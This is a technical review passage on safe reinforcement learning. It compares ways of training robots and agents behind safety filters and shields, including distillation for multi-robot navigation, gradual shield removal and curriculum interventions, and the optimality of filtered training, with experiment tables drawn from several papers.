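The main comparison used three robots and four round obstacles in an arena 10 metres square. The robots controlled their acceleration and sensed only what was within 3 metres. They started evenly spaced on a circle with their goals on the opposite side, so they all had to cross the crowded centre. Gadipudi and colleagues trained five versions with the filter, three times each, and tested each resulting policy in 100 episodes without it. They then used the same policies, without retraining, in teams of sixteen robots with two obstacles.

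The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision and the percentage of robots that reached their goals. SAC is the standard actor-critic method from the CartPole experiments.

| Training behind the filter | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
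| SAC and distillation | 0.0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0.0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |

The SAC teams had no collisions in training but collided almost every time without the filter, so they relied on it almost completely. It is unclear whether their skill had also degraded, because none of the five versions trained without a filter for comparison. The SAC teams also had no correction penalty, so nothing in their reward discouraged them from proposing unsafe actions.

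Switching to implicit Q-learning removed most of the collisions. Action aliasing is probably the main cause of the SAC failure, but it may not explain the whole 90-point difference, because the switch also made the policy imitate the filter's corrections, with extra weight.

Without distillation, both versions collided in every episode with teams of sixteen. Sixteen robots form 120 pairs, and when that many cross, they produce near-collisions that don't appear in a record of three well-separated robots. Removing the filter only in the training scenes would have made implicit Q-learning look nearly adequate.

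With distillation, the choice of learning rule matters much less. Implicit Q-learning had fewer collisions than SAC in the large teams, 7 percent compared with 13, but this advantage depended on the settings. Collisions rose to 13.3 percent when Gadipudi and colleagues raised τ from 0.7 to 0.9, and were between 12 and 15.7 percent at every other sensing radius they tried. Distillation without reinforcement learning was the safest version with sixteen robots, although about 7 percent of the robots failed to reach their goals.

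Results in the training scenes can be misleading when choosing how heavily to weight distillation against reward. The figure-eight task had a similar problem, where the best penalty weight with the filter on was disastrous with it off. Cutting the distillation weight from 50 to 10 raised the share of robots reaching their goals in the training scenes from 93.4 to 97.9 percent, still without a collision, so an engineer who looked only at those scenes would choose 10. With sixteen robots, however, that policy collided in 36 percent of episodes, compared with 7 percent at a weight of 50 and 1.3 percent at 100.

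Avoiding collisions also kept some robots from reaching their goals. In the training scenes, the default policy left 6.6 percent of robots short, because robots that sense only their surroundings tend to wait when a gap is narrow. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this limit to the scenes, since their filter itself got only 95 percent of robots to their goals. But the policy with the lower distillation weight got more than 95 percent there without collisions, so at least part of the limit must come from the controller that the policies were copying.

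### How far an error can carry

Gadipudi and colleagues also proved a bound on what happens when the policy copies the filter imperfectly. Let h be the distance to an obstacle or another robot, minus a safety margin ρ. A collision then requires h to fall below −ρ. As for the navigating robot, the filter's rule is that h may not shrink faster than αh per second. Let ν be the amount by which the unfiltered policy breaks this rule at a given step, in metres per second. For robots that control their velocity directly,

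h_t ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵗ h₀ − Δt Σ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ ν_{t−1−k}

where the sum runs over k from 0 to t − 1. Their simulation used α = 3 and steps of Δt = 0.05 seconds, so each violation loses 15 percent of its influence at every later step. After one second, about 4 percent remains.

If ν never exceeds some level ν̄, the inequality gives h ≥ −ν̄/α for as long as the team runs, because once h is negative, the rule requires the robot to back away at a speed that increases with its depth into the margin. A robot that always falls short of the rule's requirement by 0.1 metres per second goes no deeper than 3.3 centimetres, where the required retreat speed is also 0.1 metres per second. The margin around obstacles was 7.5 centimetres, so violations that stay below 0.225 metres per second cannot cause a crash, however long they last.

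Distillation limits ν because a policy whose actions are close to the filter's can't break the filter's rule by much. For an obstacle, ν is at most the distance between the two actions plus any violation in the filter's action. For a pair of robots, the distance is multiplied by √2. A robot can't always match the filter's action, since that may depend on its neighbour's intended action. But if both robots follow their halves of the shared rule closely enough, they don't collide.

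### What coverage demands

The loss measures errors at the states chosen for training, and the team may spend its time elsewhere. To connect the two, Gadipudi and colleagues assume that there is a constant C such that, for every set of states E and every step,

(probability that the unfiltered team is in E) ≤ C × (share of training queries in E)

If the team spends 1 percent of its time in one kind of tight crossing and C is 2, at least 0.5 percent of the queries must come from that kind of crossing. If the team ever enters a kind of state that the queries leave out, no finite C is large enough. The idea comes from research on learning from recorded data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that covering the states and actions of one particular policy is a much weaker requirement than covering those of every possible policy.

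It is still hard to make the queries represent the states that the policy visits, because those states depend on how training turns out. Researchers can design the queries, which they can't do with a fixed record, but they have to run the finished policy without its filter to check the design. In one test, a policy trained with five robots had a typical violation of 0.05 metres per second, both at the query states and when it ran unfiltered with five robots. With sixteen robots, the violation during unfiltered runs rose to 0.17 metres per second and 16.3 percent of episodes had a collision, so the queries no longer represented the states the policy visited.

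Under the coverage assumption, the chance of colliding with a particular obstacle or robot at any one step is at most

C × (average of ν² over the queries) / (αρ)²

Gadipudi and colleagues' bound is too loose to support their conclusion that the training loss certifies the safety of the unfiltered policy. With a typical violation of 0.05 and C = 1, the bound is about 5 percent per step for an obstacle and 0.7 percent for another robot, which has a wider margin. Episodes can last 1,000 steps, and over that many steps the bound exceeds 100 percent in both cases. The five-robot policy actually collided in 0.7 percent of episodes.

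The theory is better at explaining which policies will be safe. Across 21 policies for velocity-controlled robots, ranking by distillation loss closely matched ranking by collision rate, with a correlation of 0.86. For robots that control their acceleration, the bound on h has an additional error term that can use up most of the margin at this step length, so the researchers relied on measured collisions instead. The sixteen-robot results in the table and all the flights used acceleration-controlled robots, so the theory gives them a weaker guarantee.

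### A correction penalty with several robots

Gadipudi and colleagues compared their method with CBF-RL, the combination of filter and penalty that worked well for Yang and colleagues' navigating robot. With one robot, the two methods performed about equally well. With three acceleration-controlled robots and local sensing, CBF-RL collided in 22.7 percent of episodes with two obstacles and 44 percent with four. In the four-obstacle scenes, only 11.4 percent of its robots reached their goals. The distilled policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. Distilled policies that received the full scene collided in 7 to 8 percent of episodes with three robots and four obstacles, mostly by cutting too close through narrow gaps.

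The CBF-RL teams differed from the plain SAC teams only in their reward, so the penalty reduced collisions, from 98.3 to 44 percent. It also nearly stopped the robots from crossing. Even with the filter on, they reached at most 13 percent of their goals in these scenes, so the problem came from training, not from removing the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages robots from approaching anything, and every route through a crowd requires approaching something. However, the penalty as they define it is zero for a robot that approaches slowly enough. Perhaps the random variation in SAC's actions broke some limit so often in a crowd that robots got more reward by staying away.

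Gadipudi and colleagues tested CBF-RL under less favorable conditions than the original work did. They trained it with SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO. They tried three penalty weights with one run each and kept the one with the fewest collisions, which was also the largest. Their own policies had a controller to imitate that could already reach the goals. The results show that this adaptation of CBF-RL fails in crowded crossings, but a version with more tuning might do better.

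### Eighteen flights

The researchers then flew the acceleration-controlled policies without a filter on Crazyflies, which are palm-sized drones with four rotors. Sixteen flights used three drones, the same number as in training, and two used five. In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact.

In the remaining flight, four obstacles stood close together in a row. Two drones met in the central opening, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched. The drones were following their commands accurately, so the policy was at fault. No other flight used that layout. If all 18 flights had been alike, 17 successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 73 percent to nearly 100 percent. The flights differed, so even that range is optimistic for difficult layouts.

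The flight conditions were fairly gentle. The drones flew at a fixed height, at no more than about 0.4 metres per second in each direction. A motion-capture system supplied their positions and a laptop ran the policy. In the local-sensing flights, each drone's input was still limited to what it would have sensed locally. The obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 centimetres, but the researchers gave the policy a radius of 30 centimetres. In four flights a drone entered one of these larger circles, which would have counted as a collision in the simulator, but no propeller came within 3 centimetres of a bucket.

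### What the method needs from its filter

Distillation requires a filter whose outputs are good even in states nobody has visited. That was easy here because the robots and obstacles were circles of known size, so a short formula gave every barrier. The policy also received the barrier values as part of its input. Choi and colleagues note that a valid barrier often has to be designed by hand for each system. In *FAITH*, the filter is a learned network. A policy could be distilled from it too, but it would also copy the network's mistakes, which are likely to be worst in the rarely visited states where distillation needs the filter most.

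A barrier formula can also allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. Cinun and Hu (2026) point out in *SAFTER* that a robot with limited braking power may respect every current distance limit and still be unable to stop in time. Their filter therefore checks that an emergency stop would remain possible after each action. They also train the critic on executed actions, but they pass its gradient back through the filter to the actor and keep the filter on after training. The synthetic states of Gadipudi and colleagues include approaches that no available acceleration could stop. In those states, even the filter's action violates the constraint, so the policy can only learn the least bad response.

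### Alternating task updates with safety corrections

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, also use a filter to train a policy, but they separate the two goals that Gadipudi and colleagues add together in one objective. Their policy learns to drive a simulated racing car by imitating an expert that sometimes leaves the track. After each imitation update, they apply up to eight safety updates, which pull the policy's own actions towards the filter's corrected versions. They recompute the corrections before every safety update.

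A squared penalty allows a small overshoot, as in the example of the robot at the wall. Alternating is meant to avoid this by including blocks of pure safety updates, in which the task objective does not counteract the safety objective.

Without a filter, plain imitation broke the limits in 15.3 percent of episodes. Imitating an expert whose actions the filter had already corrected reduced this to 6.7 percent, so safe examples alone were not enough. A weighted sum of the imitation and safety objectives gave 5.8 percent at its best weight. Alternating between imitation and safety updates gave 1 percent, with laps as fast as plain imitation's, but only when the safety updates were strong. At the three lowest safety weights, violations averaged about 13 percent, slightly worse than the weighted sum at the same weights.

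Cao and Borrelli proved that alternation converges to safe actions on the training states under certain conditions, but those conditions did not hold in the racing task, where the filter corrected only about 7 percent of the states. They instead attributed the improvement to the training data, which grew as the policy drove, because the safety updates changed where it went. When they trained new policies by plain imitation on the data from an alternating run, 13 of 360 episodes had a violation, compared with 110 of 360 for data from a plain run. Because their guarantee covers only the training states, they still recommend a filter as a fallback while the car is running.

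## Switching the shield off suddenly or gradually

Most of the remedies described so far kept the shield fully active until training ended. An engineer can also withdraw it earlier, while the agent can still learn from acting without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tried this on six small grid tasks. Agents that began with a shield and then lost it ended up safer than agents that never had one.

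### Six tasks with a limited view

In all six tasks, the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In *Obstacle*, it crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it started or how far each move takes it. In *Refuel*, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery must cross a grid without running out of energy. The other tasks involve dodging robots, catching one, or collecting a valuable rock and leaving dangerous ones alone.

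The blocking shield tracks every position the agent could be in, given what it has observed. It allows an action only if the agent could still avoid all harm and eventually reach the goal from any of those positions. It therefore blocks moves that lead to dead ends as well as those that cause crashes. Building the shield required knowing which moves could lead where, but not how likely each outcome was. Computing it took between 2 seconds and 3 minutes per task.

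The main agents trained with REINFORCE for 5,000 episodes. Some had no shield and others had a permanent one. Two more groups had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes. One group then lost it at once, while the other group's shield operated with a probability p that fell from 1 to 0.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |
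| Sudden removal after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Carr and colleagues label these figures "violations per episode", but an episode can contain only one violation, so they must be totals, averaged over the six tasks. The first column covers the 5,000 training episodes, so the unshielded agents failed in 63 percent of them. The researchers do not give the number of episodes behind the second column, but it must be more than 1,000, since there were 1,023 violations. If it was also 5,000, the failure rates after learning were about 20 percent with no shield, 10 percent after sudden removal and 0.1 percent after gradual removal.

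The 1,000 protected episodes explain only part of the lower failure total for sudden removal. An unshielded agent can fail at most 1,000 times in its first 1,000 episodes, so the unshielded agents failed at least 2,153 times in the other 4,000. The agents that suddenly lost their shields failed 1,867 times in their 4,000 unprotected episodes.

This result is compatible with the *Snake* experiments, where shielded learners did worse alone, because the agents here kept learning after the shield was removed and could correct their mistakes. The 1,867 failures suggest that they still had a lot to learn when they lost the shield. Carr and colleagues expected this, and describe an agent in that position as overly reliant on the shield. To measure how much skill the agents had gained while shielded, the researchers would have had to freeze the policies at episode 1,000 and test them unshielded.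 The zeros for the permanent shield don't measure this, because those agents kept their shields on.

The averages may also hide large differences between tasks. If there were 5,000 test episodes per task, a single task could account for all the failures after sudden removal. In the runs whose rewards Carr and colleagues plot, the agents lost the shield but kept the program that tracks their possible positions, so they still had some help.

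### Why early protection helped

Rewards in these tasks are rare, and an agent that dies early seldom finds one. In *Obstacle*, an agent moving at random crashes after about 12 steps. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the goal after about 47 steps. In *Evade*, the shield raises a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1 percent to 8 percent. An agent that has reached the goal a few times with the shield on can still aim for it after the shield is switched off.

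Unshielded agents sometimes learned to avoid danger but scored poorly. In *Avoid*, they stayed in a corner that the patrolling robots never visited, for an average reward of −100 when the best possible was 991. A shielded agent can easily outperform agents like these. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. The benefit of early shielding therefore depended on how hard the tasks were to learn without a shield.

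In *Obstacle*, telling an agent which actions were safe worked less well than shielding it. An unshielded agent that received the shield's list of safe actions as an input, but could ignore it, did worse than a shielded agent that received only the raw observations.

The shield did not help in every environment. In *Evade* it seldom restricted the agent and made little difference to its learning. In *Refuel* it sent the rover back to recharge whenever the rover might get stranded. In shorter episodes, the shielded rover ran out of time, while the unshielded one took the risk and often reached the goal in under 13 steps.

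### What an unshielded step costs

As in the cliff example, each step without the shield restores the missing learning signal but risks a real failure. The schedule for removing the shield determines when the agent takes those risks.

Suppose an agent would still choose an unsafe action in half its episodes when removal of the shield begins. If the shield is switched off all at once, about 50 of the next 100 episodes will end in failure. If it stays on 98 percent of the time, about one will, and the agent can keep learning how to reach the goal from the rest. As the agent becomes safer, the shield can be on less often without more episodes ending in failure.

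The drop from 1,867 violations to 27 suggests that an agent doesn't need a fixed number of failures to learn a hazard. If it did, gradual removal would only spread the same failures over more episodes. REINFORCE adjusts all of an episode's actions according to the reward that followed, so the agent may learn more from one crash among many successes than from one among many crashes. Alternatively, p may have fallen slowly, so that the shield kept catching mistakes for much of the training. Carr and colleagues do not report how long the removal took, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

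Even gradual removal caused 27 failures per task on average, which could be too many for a physical robot or car.

### Shields that start late or change during training

The opposite schedule makes sense when the shield has to learn. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, trained an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate what will follow each action. Their "latent" shield overrides an action if too many of the simulated futures contain a violation. Early in training, the model is inaccurate and may mark every state as unsafe. The shield would then stop the agent from collecting the data needed to correct the model.

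They therefore trained the agent in a grid world without the shield for the first 10 episodes. The shield then operated in every third episode, in every other episode from the 20th, and in every episode from the 30th. Over the first 100 episodes, agents trained on this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents shielded from the start.

On a fixed grid, the finished agents averaged 0.30 violations per test episode, compared with 2.25 for unshielded agents, and earned more reward. Training violations fell from 2,306 to 1,262. But when the grid changed between episodes, training violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018, so the late shield prevented few of them. The shield was part of the finished agent, so the lower test violation rate doesn't measure what the policy had learned by itself.

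He and colleagues also trained agents behind a shield that consulted the simulator and prevented every violation. They compared the agents' models on predicting the next ten frames of a sequence, and the latent-shielded agent's model looked the most accurate. They suggest that the agent behind the simulator-based shield struggled to represent unsafe states because it had never entered one. This is only slight evidence, since they compared the predictions by eye on one sequence.

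A shield that adapts throughout training can have the same problem. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built one that is given the possible outcomes but must estimate their probabilities. Suppose the data so far put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent, and the limit is 20 percent. A cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never gathers the data that would narrow the range. To prevent this, the researchers let the agent take a random, unshielded action on 5 percent of steps.

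They repeated every run 100 times. In a task where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2 percent of episodes when the agent trained without a shield. That agent had crashed often during training, but the rewards outweighed the penalties. With the adaptive shield, the final policy was unsafe in about 4 percent of episodes, although the agent collected less than half as much reward as one whose shield used the true probabilities.

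Updating the shield more often raised the reward in one task but lowered it in another. In the second task, where an ant must get past a predator, agents earned an average of −10.7 with updates every 250 episodes and 6.1 with updates every 2,000, and the frequent updates also made the final policy less safe. Brorholt and colleagues note that a large update effectively gives the agent a different environment to adapt to, which may explain why frequent updates can do harm. Their method delivers the policy together with its final shield, so these results do not measure how well the agent would perform without the shield.

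### Withdrawing help as the student improves

A schedule can respond to the agent's progress instead of following a fixed timetable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, trained a simulated car to change lanes on a highway. Its teacher was a second policy trained beforehand in a simpler environment. The student drove until it got too close to another vehicle, and the teacher then drove for the rest of the episode.

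The measure of closeness, or cost, is 0 when the car is at least 1.2 seconds from its neighbours and rises to 1 as the gap disappears. The teacher takes over when the cost exceeds a threshold τ, which the program updates after each block of training:

τ ← τ + κ(r* − r)

Here r is the share of recent steps on which the teacher drove, r* is a reference rate, and κ is 0.5. The program keeps τ between 0 and a maximum. Of the four reference rates the researchers tried, 5 percent worked best. At that setting, if the teacher drove on 1 percent of recent steps, the threshold rises by 0.02, and the student can get slightly closer to other cars before the teacher takes over.

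Under this rule, a higher threshold reduces the number of interventions even if the student drives exactly as before, and the lower intervention rate then raises the threshold again. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that the student has improved, and the crash tests are more informative.

In light, medium and heavy traffic, the finished students crashed in 1, 1 and 2 percent of episodes. Students trained with a fixed intervention setting crashed in 7, 6 and 9 percent. Agents trained with a standard safe-learning method and no teacher crashed about as often, in 6, 8 and 9 percent. So students whose teacher never adjusted its help seem to have been no safer than agents trained without a teacher, although the methods also differed in other ways.

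The student outperformed its teacher in medium traffic, earning a reward of 47.3 to the teacher's 30.4, while both crashed in 1 percent of episodes. But much of the student's safety did not carry over to unfamiliar traffic. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic from a Californian highway around the car, the student's crash rate rose to 9 percent, which was still the lowest of the five methods they compared.

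In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the executed action is a weighted average of the agent's proposal and a safe controller's action. The controller's weight rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the safety boundary. The agent learns how sharply the weight rises, and therefore how much help to accept. Halfway to the boundary, the weight is 0.38 at a sharpness of 1 but only 0.08 at a sharpness of 5.

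One test of this used a cart balancing a pole, where the safe controller steered towards the centre of the track but the task rewarded a position 10 or 20 centimetres away. With an abrupt switch between agent and controller, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps, whereas with the weighted average the controller's share kept falling. But the controller's weight is always 1 at the boundary of the safe region, so the agent gains independence only inside that region and never learns what lies beyond it.

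### Choosing a sequence of interventions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta et al., 2020) compares safe training to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Parents start with training wheels, then run alongside ready to catch the child, and later rely on elbow and knee guards. In the paper's system, a teacher program chooses among several interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student from those states to a safe one. The teacher switches to the next intervention when the student earns a high enough return and triggers few enough rescues.

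They also proved a condition under which a student can do without its teacher. Suppose the real task allows an average of κ failures per episode, and during training the student averages at most τ rescues and κ′ failures per episode. If τ + κ′ ≤ κ, the same policy meets the limit without the teacher. This is because protected and unprotected runs are identical until the first rescue, so an unprotected student can fail only in runs where, with the teacher, it would have been rescued or failed anyway.

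The same reasoning applies to other shields. If a fixed policy triggers its shield in 1 percent of episodes and never fails with it, the policy will fail in at most 1 percent of episodes without it, provided that the environment stays the same. Cao and Borrelli warn that an unfiltered policy does not inherit its filter's guarantee, but this weaker guarantee still holds for a policy that rarely triggers its filter. The rate must be counted per episode, because a shield that intervenes on 1 percent of steps could be active in most episodes of 250 steps, which would make the bound almost useless.

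In the first experiment, students had to cross a grid of frozen lakes. A hard reset returned them to the start whenever they came next to a hazard, and students trained only with hard resets never explored enough to find the goal. A soft reset moved them back one step. Students trained with soft resets found the goal but then stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way the real task did not allow. The best curriculum began with soft resets and switched to hard ones.

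In the second experiment, students had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The "narrow" intervention kept them close to a safe approach, and the "wide" one gave them more room. The researchers trained ten students in each condition and tested them in the original environment, without a teacher:

| Interventions in training | Successful landings (%) | Failures in tests (%) | Failures in training, average |
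|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 7.9 | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow | 72.4 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| Wide | 81.4 | 17.6 | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4 | 10.5 | 1.6 |

Unlike the six-task experiment, this one tests finished policies with the shield removed and compares them with policies trained without a shield. Students trained with the narrow intervention failed almost four times as often as students trained without protection. The sequence closed most of that gap, with fewer than two failures per student during training. The remaining difference may be due to chance, since it reversed in a version with noisy sensors, where students failed in 10.5 percent of tests after the sequence and 11.8 percent after unprotected training.

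These students recovered most of the missing skill without a phase of unprotected training. The teacher let them get closer to danger but still rescued them, so they saw more of the states they would face alone. This avoids much of the downside of switching a shield off, but it requires an intervention that still works when the agent is close to failure.

It also requires a search for the right sequence. In the frozen-lake task, the program tried curricula on 30 students before settling on one. Turchetta and colleagues scored each finished student in the original environment without protection, so the search can cause failures that the training counts leave out. Reusing a curriculum can reduce the searching and these failures. The landing sequence also worked for students with noisier sensors or a smaller network, so engineers might find a sequence in simulation and apply it to physical robots.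 *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes a method that needs no pre-trained teacher and uses rules of thumb to adjust the agent's safety budget, a limit on constraint violations, during training.

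## Keeping the filter in place after training

The remedies so far prepare an agent to act without its filter, but many engineers never intend to remove it. If the filter always stays on, an agent that relies on it may lose nothing. The best support for this view comes from *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, in which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues proved that an agent trained with an ideal filter, and run with the same filter afterwards, can earn as much reward as any safe agent could.

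### A guarantee for the agent and filter together

The theorem concerns failures whose probability must be zero. An agent can be in a state where it has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so if it is 8 metres from a wall, it will crash whatever it does. The safe set, Ω*, excludes such states. It is the largest set of states in which an agent can always stay without failing, whatever random events occur.

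An action is safe in state s if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. With C(s, p) again standing for the action executed after proposal p, a filter is perfect if, everywhere in Ω*,

C(s, p) is safe for every p, and C(s, p) = p whenever p is safe

The first condition means that the agent never leaves the safe set. The second means that the filter intervenes only when necessary. A perfect filter would let the car approach the wall at full speed until the last moment when braking still works.

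Oh and colleagues then define a filtered decision process, which treats the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes p, its reward and next state come from C(s, p). The theorem has three parts. First, training in this process is safe, however bad the agent's proposals are. Second, as with any fixed shield, an algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes also converges here. Third, if the trained agent comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered process, the agent and filter together come within ε of the best return that any safe policy could earn in the original one.

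The third claim follows from one equation:

max over all p of [ r(s, C(s, p)) + γ E V(s′) ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

The left side is the best an agent can do in the filtered process, given a value V for each next state s′. The right side is the best a safe agent can do in the original process, given the same values. They are equal because the agent can get any safe action through the filter by proposing it, and the filter never outputs an unsafe one. Since γ is below 1, only one set of values satisfies this kind of equation, so the two problems have the same optimal values. The proof works whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one.

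### What fails without each assumption

The safety claim fails if the filter sometimes passes an unsafe action. If the filter blocks safe actions, the agent can still converge, but only to the best policy the filter allows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports an extreme example. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed perfectly safe and earned the maximum reward of 1,000 for staying upright, but the backup controller chose all of its actions.

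Even with a perfect filter, the theorem compares the agent only with other safe agents, and the best of these may earn less reward than an agent that takes risks. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, set a harder goal, to restrict an agent during training and still have it learn the best unrestricted policy. A supervisor that always blocks the same action in the same state can prevent this, because the agent never tries that action there. Chen's supervisor instead decides based on how the agent reached the state. For example, if a robot's motor may fail after two right turns in a row, the supervisor blocks a right turn only when the previous move was also a right turn. The agent may then be able to try every action in every state at least once. This doesn't help in the cliff example, because a jump is fatal however the agent reached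 the edge.

The theorem also assumes that the environment's behaviour never changes. If rain halves a car's braking power, the car needs 20 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and a filter that still allows only 10 metres will brake too late. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers such hidden changes and accounts for its uncertainty when it blocks actions. In simulated tasks outside its training conditions, it consistently led to fewer violations than other methods. But it had to learn from recorded data beforehand, and reducing violations is a weaker result than the theorem's guarantee.

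Every episode must start in the safe set. If the car starts 8 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, the filter has no safe action to choose. In such cases, the filter in *FAITH* chooses the action with the lowest predicted harm. *FAITH* tests this filter on a simulated humanoid that is pushed while near an area reserved for people. The robot stayed out of the area in 85 percent of episodes, compared with 22 percent for a walking policy with no filter. When the push was too strong to resist, the robot fell away from the area. A simpler barrier filter did almost as well on safety, at 84.5 percent.

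Finally, the same filter must run after training. If 0.5 is the best safe acceleration for the robot at the wall, a policy that proposes 3 satisfies the theorem just as well as one that proposes 0.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee how the policy performs without the filter. Replacing the filter could also cause problems. If engineers installed one that allowed 0.7, the policy that proposes 3 would execute 0.7 without having learned whether 0.7 was a good choice.

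The convergence claim also requires the algorithm to explore enough, and the proofs behind it mostly concern simpler learners than the large neural networks that robots use. The CartPole runs that stalled with a filter in place show that a learner can fail in practice even when a good policy exists.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe learning. In the *Goal* task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the *Circle* task, it earned more reward the faster it drove along a circle, and again had to avoid crossing a wall.

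The study used two approximate filters because a perfect one was infeasible to calculate for a car with at least 40 sensor readings. Both used a learned fallback policy that steers away from danger. The value-based filter overrode the agent whenever a neural network classified its proposed action as unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could safely come to a stop.

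With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in either task in any of five training runs. The value-based filter let some violations through because its network made errors, but the car still had fewer than with either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were ordinary SAC, with episodes ending after a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the average number of violations within a budget.

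Filtering did not lower the final returns. In *Goal*, both filtered agents matched SAC, and CPO reached the same level only after much longer training. In *Circle*, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster than the others and finished with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near a wall leads to many crashes, so a filter spares the agent a lot of unproductive experience in *Circle*. In *Goal*, where the car can often drive straight to its target, there was less of this experience to avoid.

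These comparisons leave out the filter's own training. Its fallback policy trained for two million steps, 20 times as many as the agents had to learn the *Goal* task, and the violation counts exclude that stage. Reusing the filter for many tasks would reduce the extra training per task. Unfiltered SAC had fewer and fewer new violations as it trained, so it was learning to avoid danger by itself. The researchers didn't report testing the filtered agents without the filter, so the results don't show how much of that skill those agents had.

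### Does a filter speed up learning?

Pranger and Könighofer also report faster learning in their two grid worlds. In one, the agent crossed slippery ground beside lava, earning 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for falling in. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably often, but fell into the lava throughout training.

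In the other, where the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, the shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. Pranger and Könighofer conclude that the shield lets the agent concentrate on the task.

Some of the published evidence for this benefit may be unreliable. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier comparisons from the original code, they found that in some studies only the safe method got easier starting states or had its settings tuned. In others, simulations continued after a crash, so the ordinary agents also had to learn to recover from situations that no real vehicle could survive. After they corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. In their own experiments, agents trained without a filter but penalized for violations were consistently among the best when tested without one.

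That criticism dates from 2022. The Safety Gymnasium study avoids at least some of these problems by giving every method the same training budget and evaluation. But the first problem also applies to the later figure-eight experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues. Only their filtered drones had safe starting states, so the filter alone may not explain how fast those drones learned.

### Learning to work with the filter

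A policy trained without its filter may repeatedly propose the same forbidden action, causing jerky motion that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call chattering. The filter can also move the robot into positions missing from the policy's training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes robots that learned tasks from demonstrations and received a filter only afterwards. A barrier-function filter often pushed them into such positions, and they struggled to recover. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path avoided this and had a 51 percent higher task success rate in simulation.

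If the filter is going to stay, a policy should learn what the filter does. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for this purpose in *Turning Safety into Competence*. Two four-legged robots played a touchdown game on a field 5.2 metres long, each trying to reach the other's line first. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policies behind this filter, without penalising corrections, and kept the filter on in matches.

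Wu and colleagues also extended the theorem to games. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. They proved that if both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe strategies in the original game. If a player could gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game, it could gain by proposing the same actions in the filtered game, since the filter would leave them unchanged, and so the filtered game would not have been in equilibrium. The result doesn't cover an opponent that is willing to play unsafely.

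The comparison methods trained without a filter and learned safety from penalties, violation budgets or early termination. Wu and colleagues tested each method both alone and with the filter added for the matches. The table shows the percentage of simulated games each method won against the others, in the symmetric game and in a version where one robot attacks and the other defends.

| Training | Symmetric, alone | Symmetric, filter added | Attack and defence, alone | Attack and defence, filter added |
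|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 56.0 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 46.0 |
| Violation penalty | 52.8 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 41.6 |
| CPO | 37.6 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

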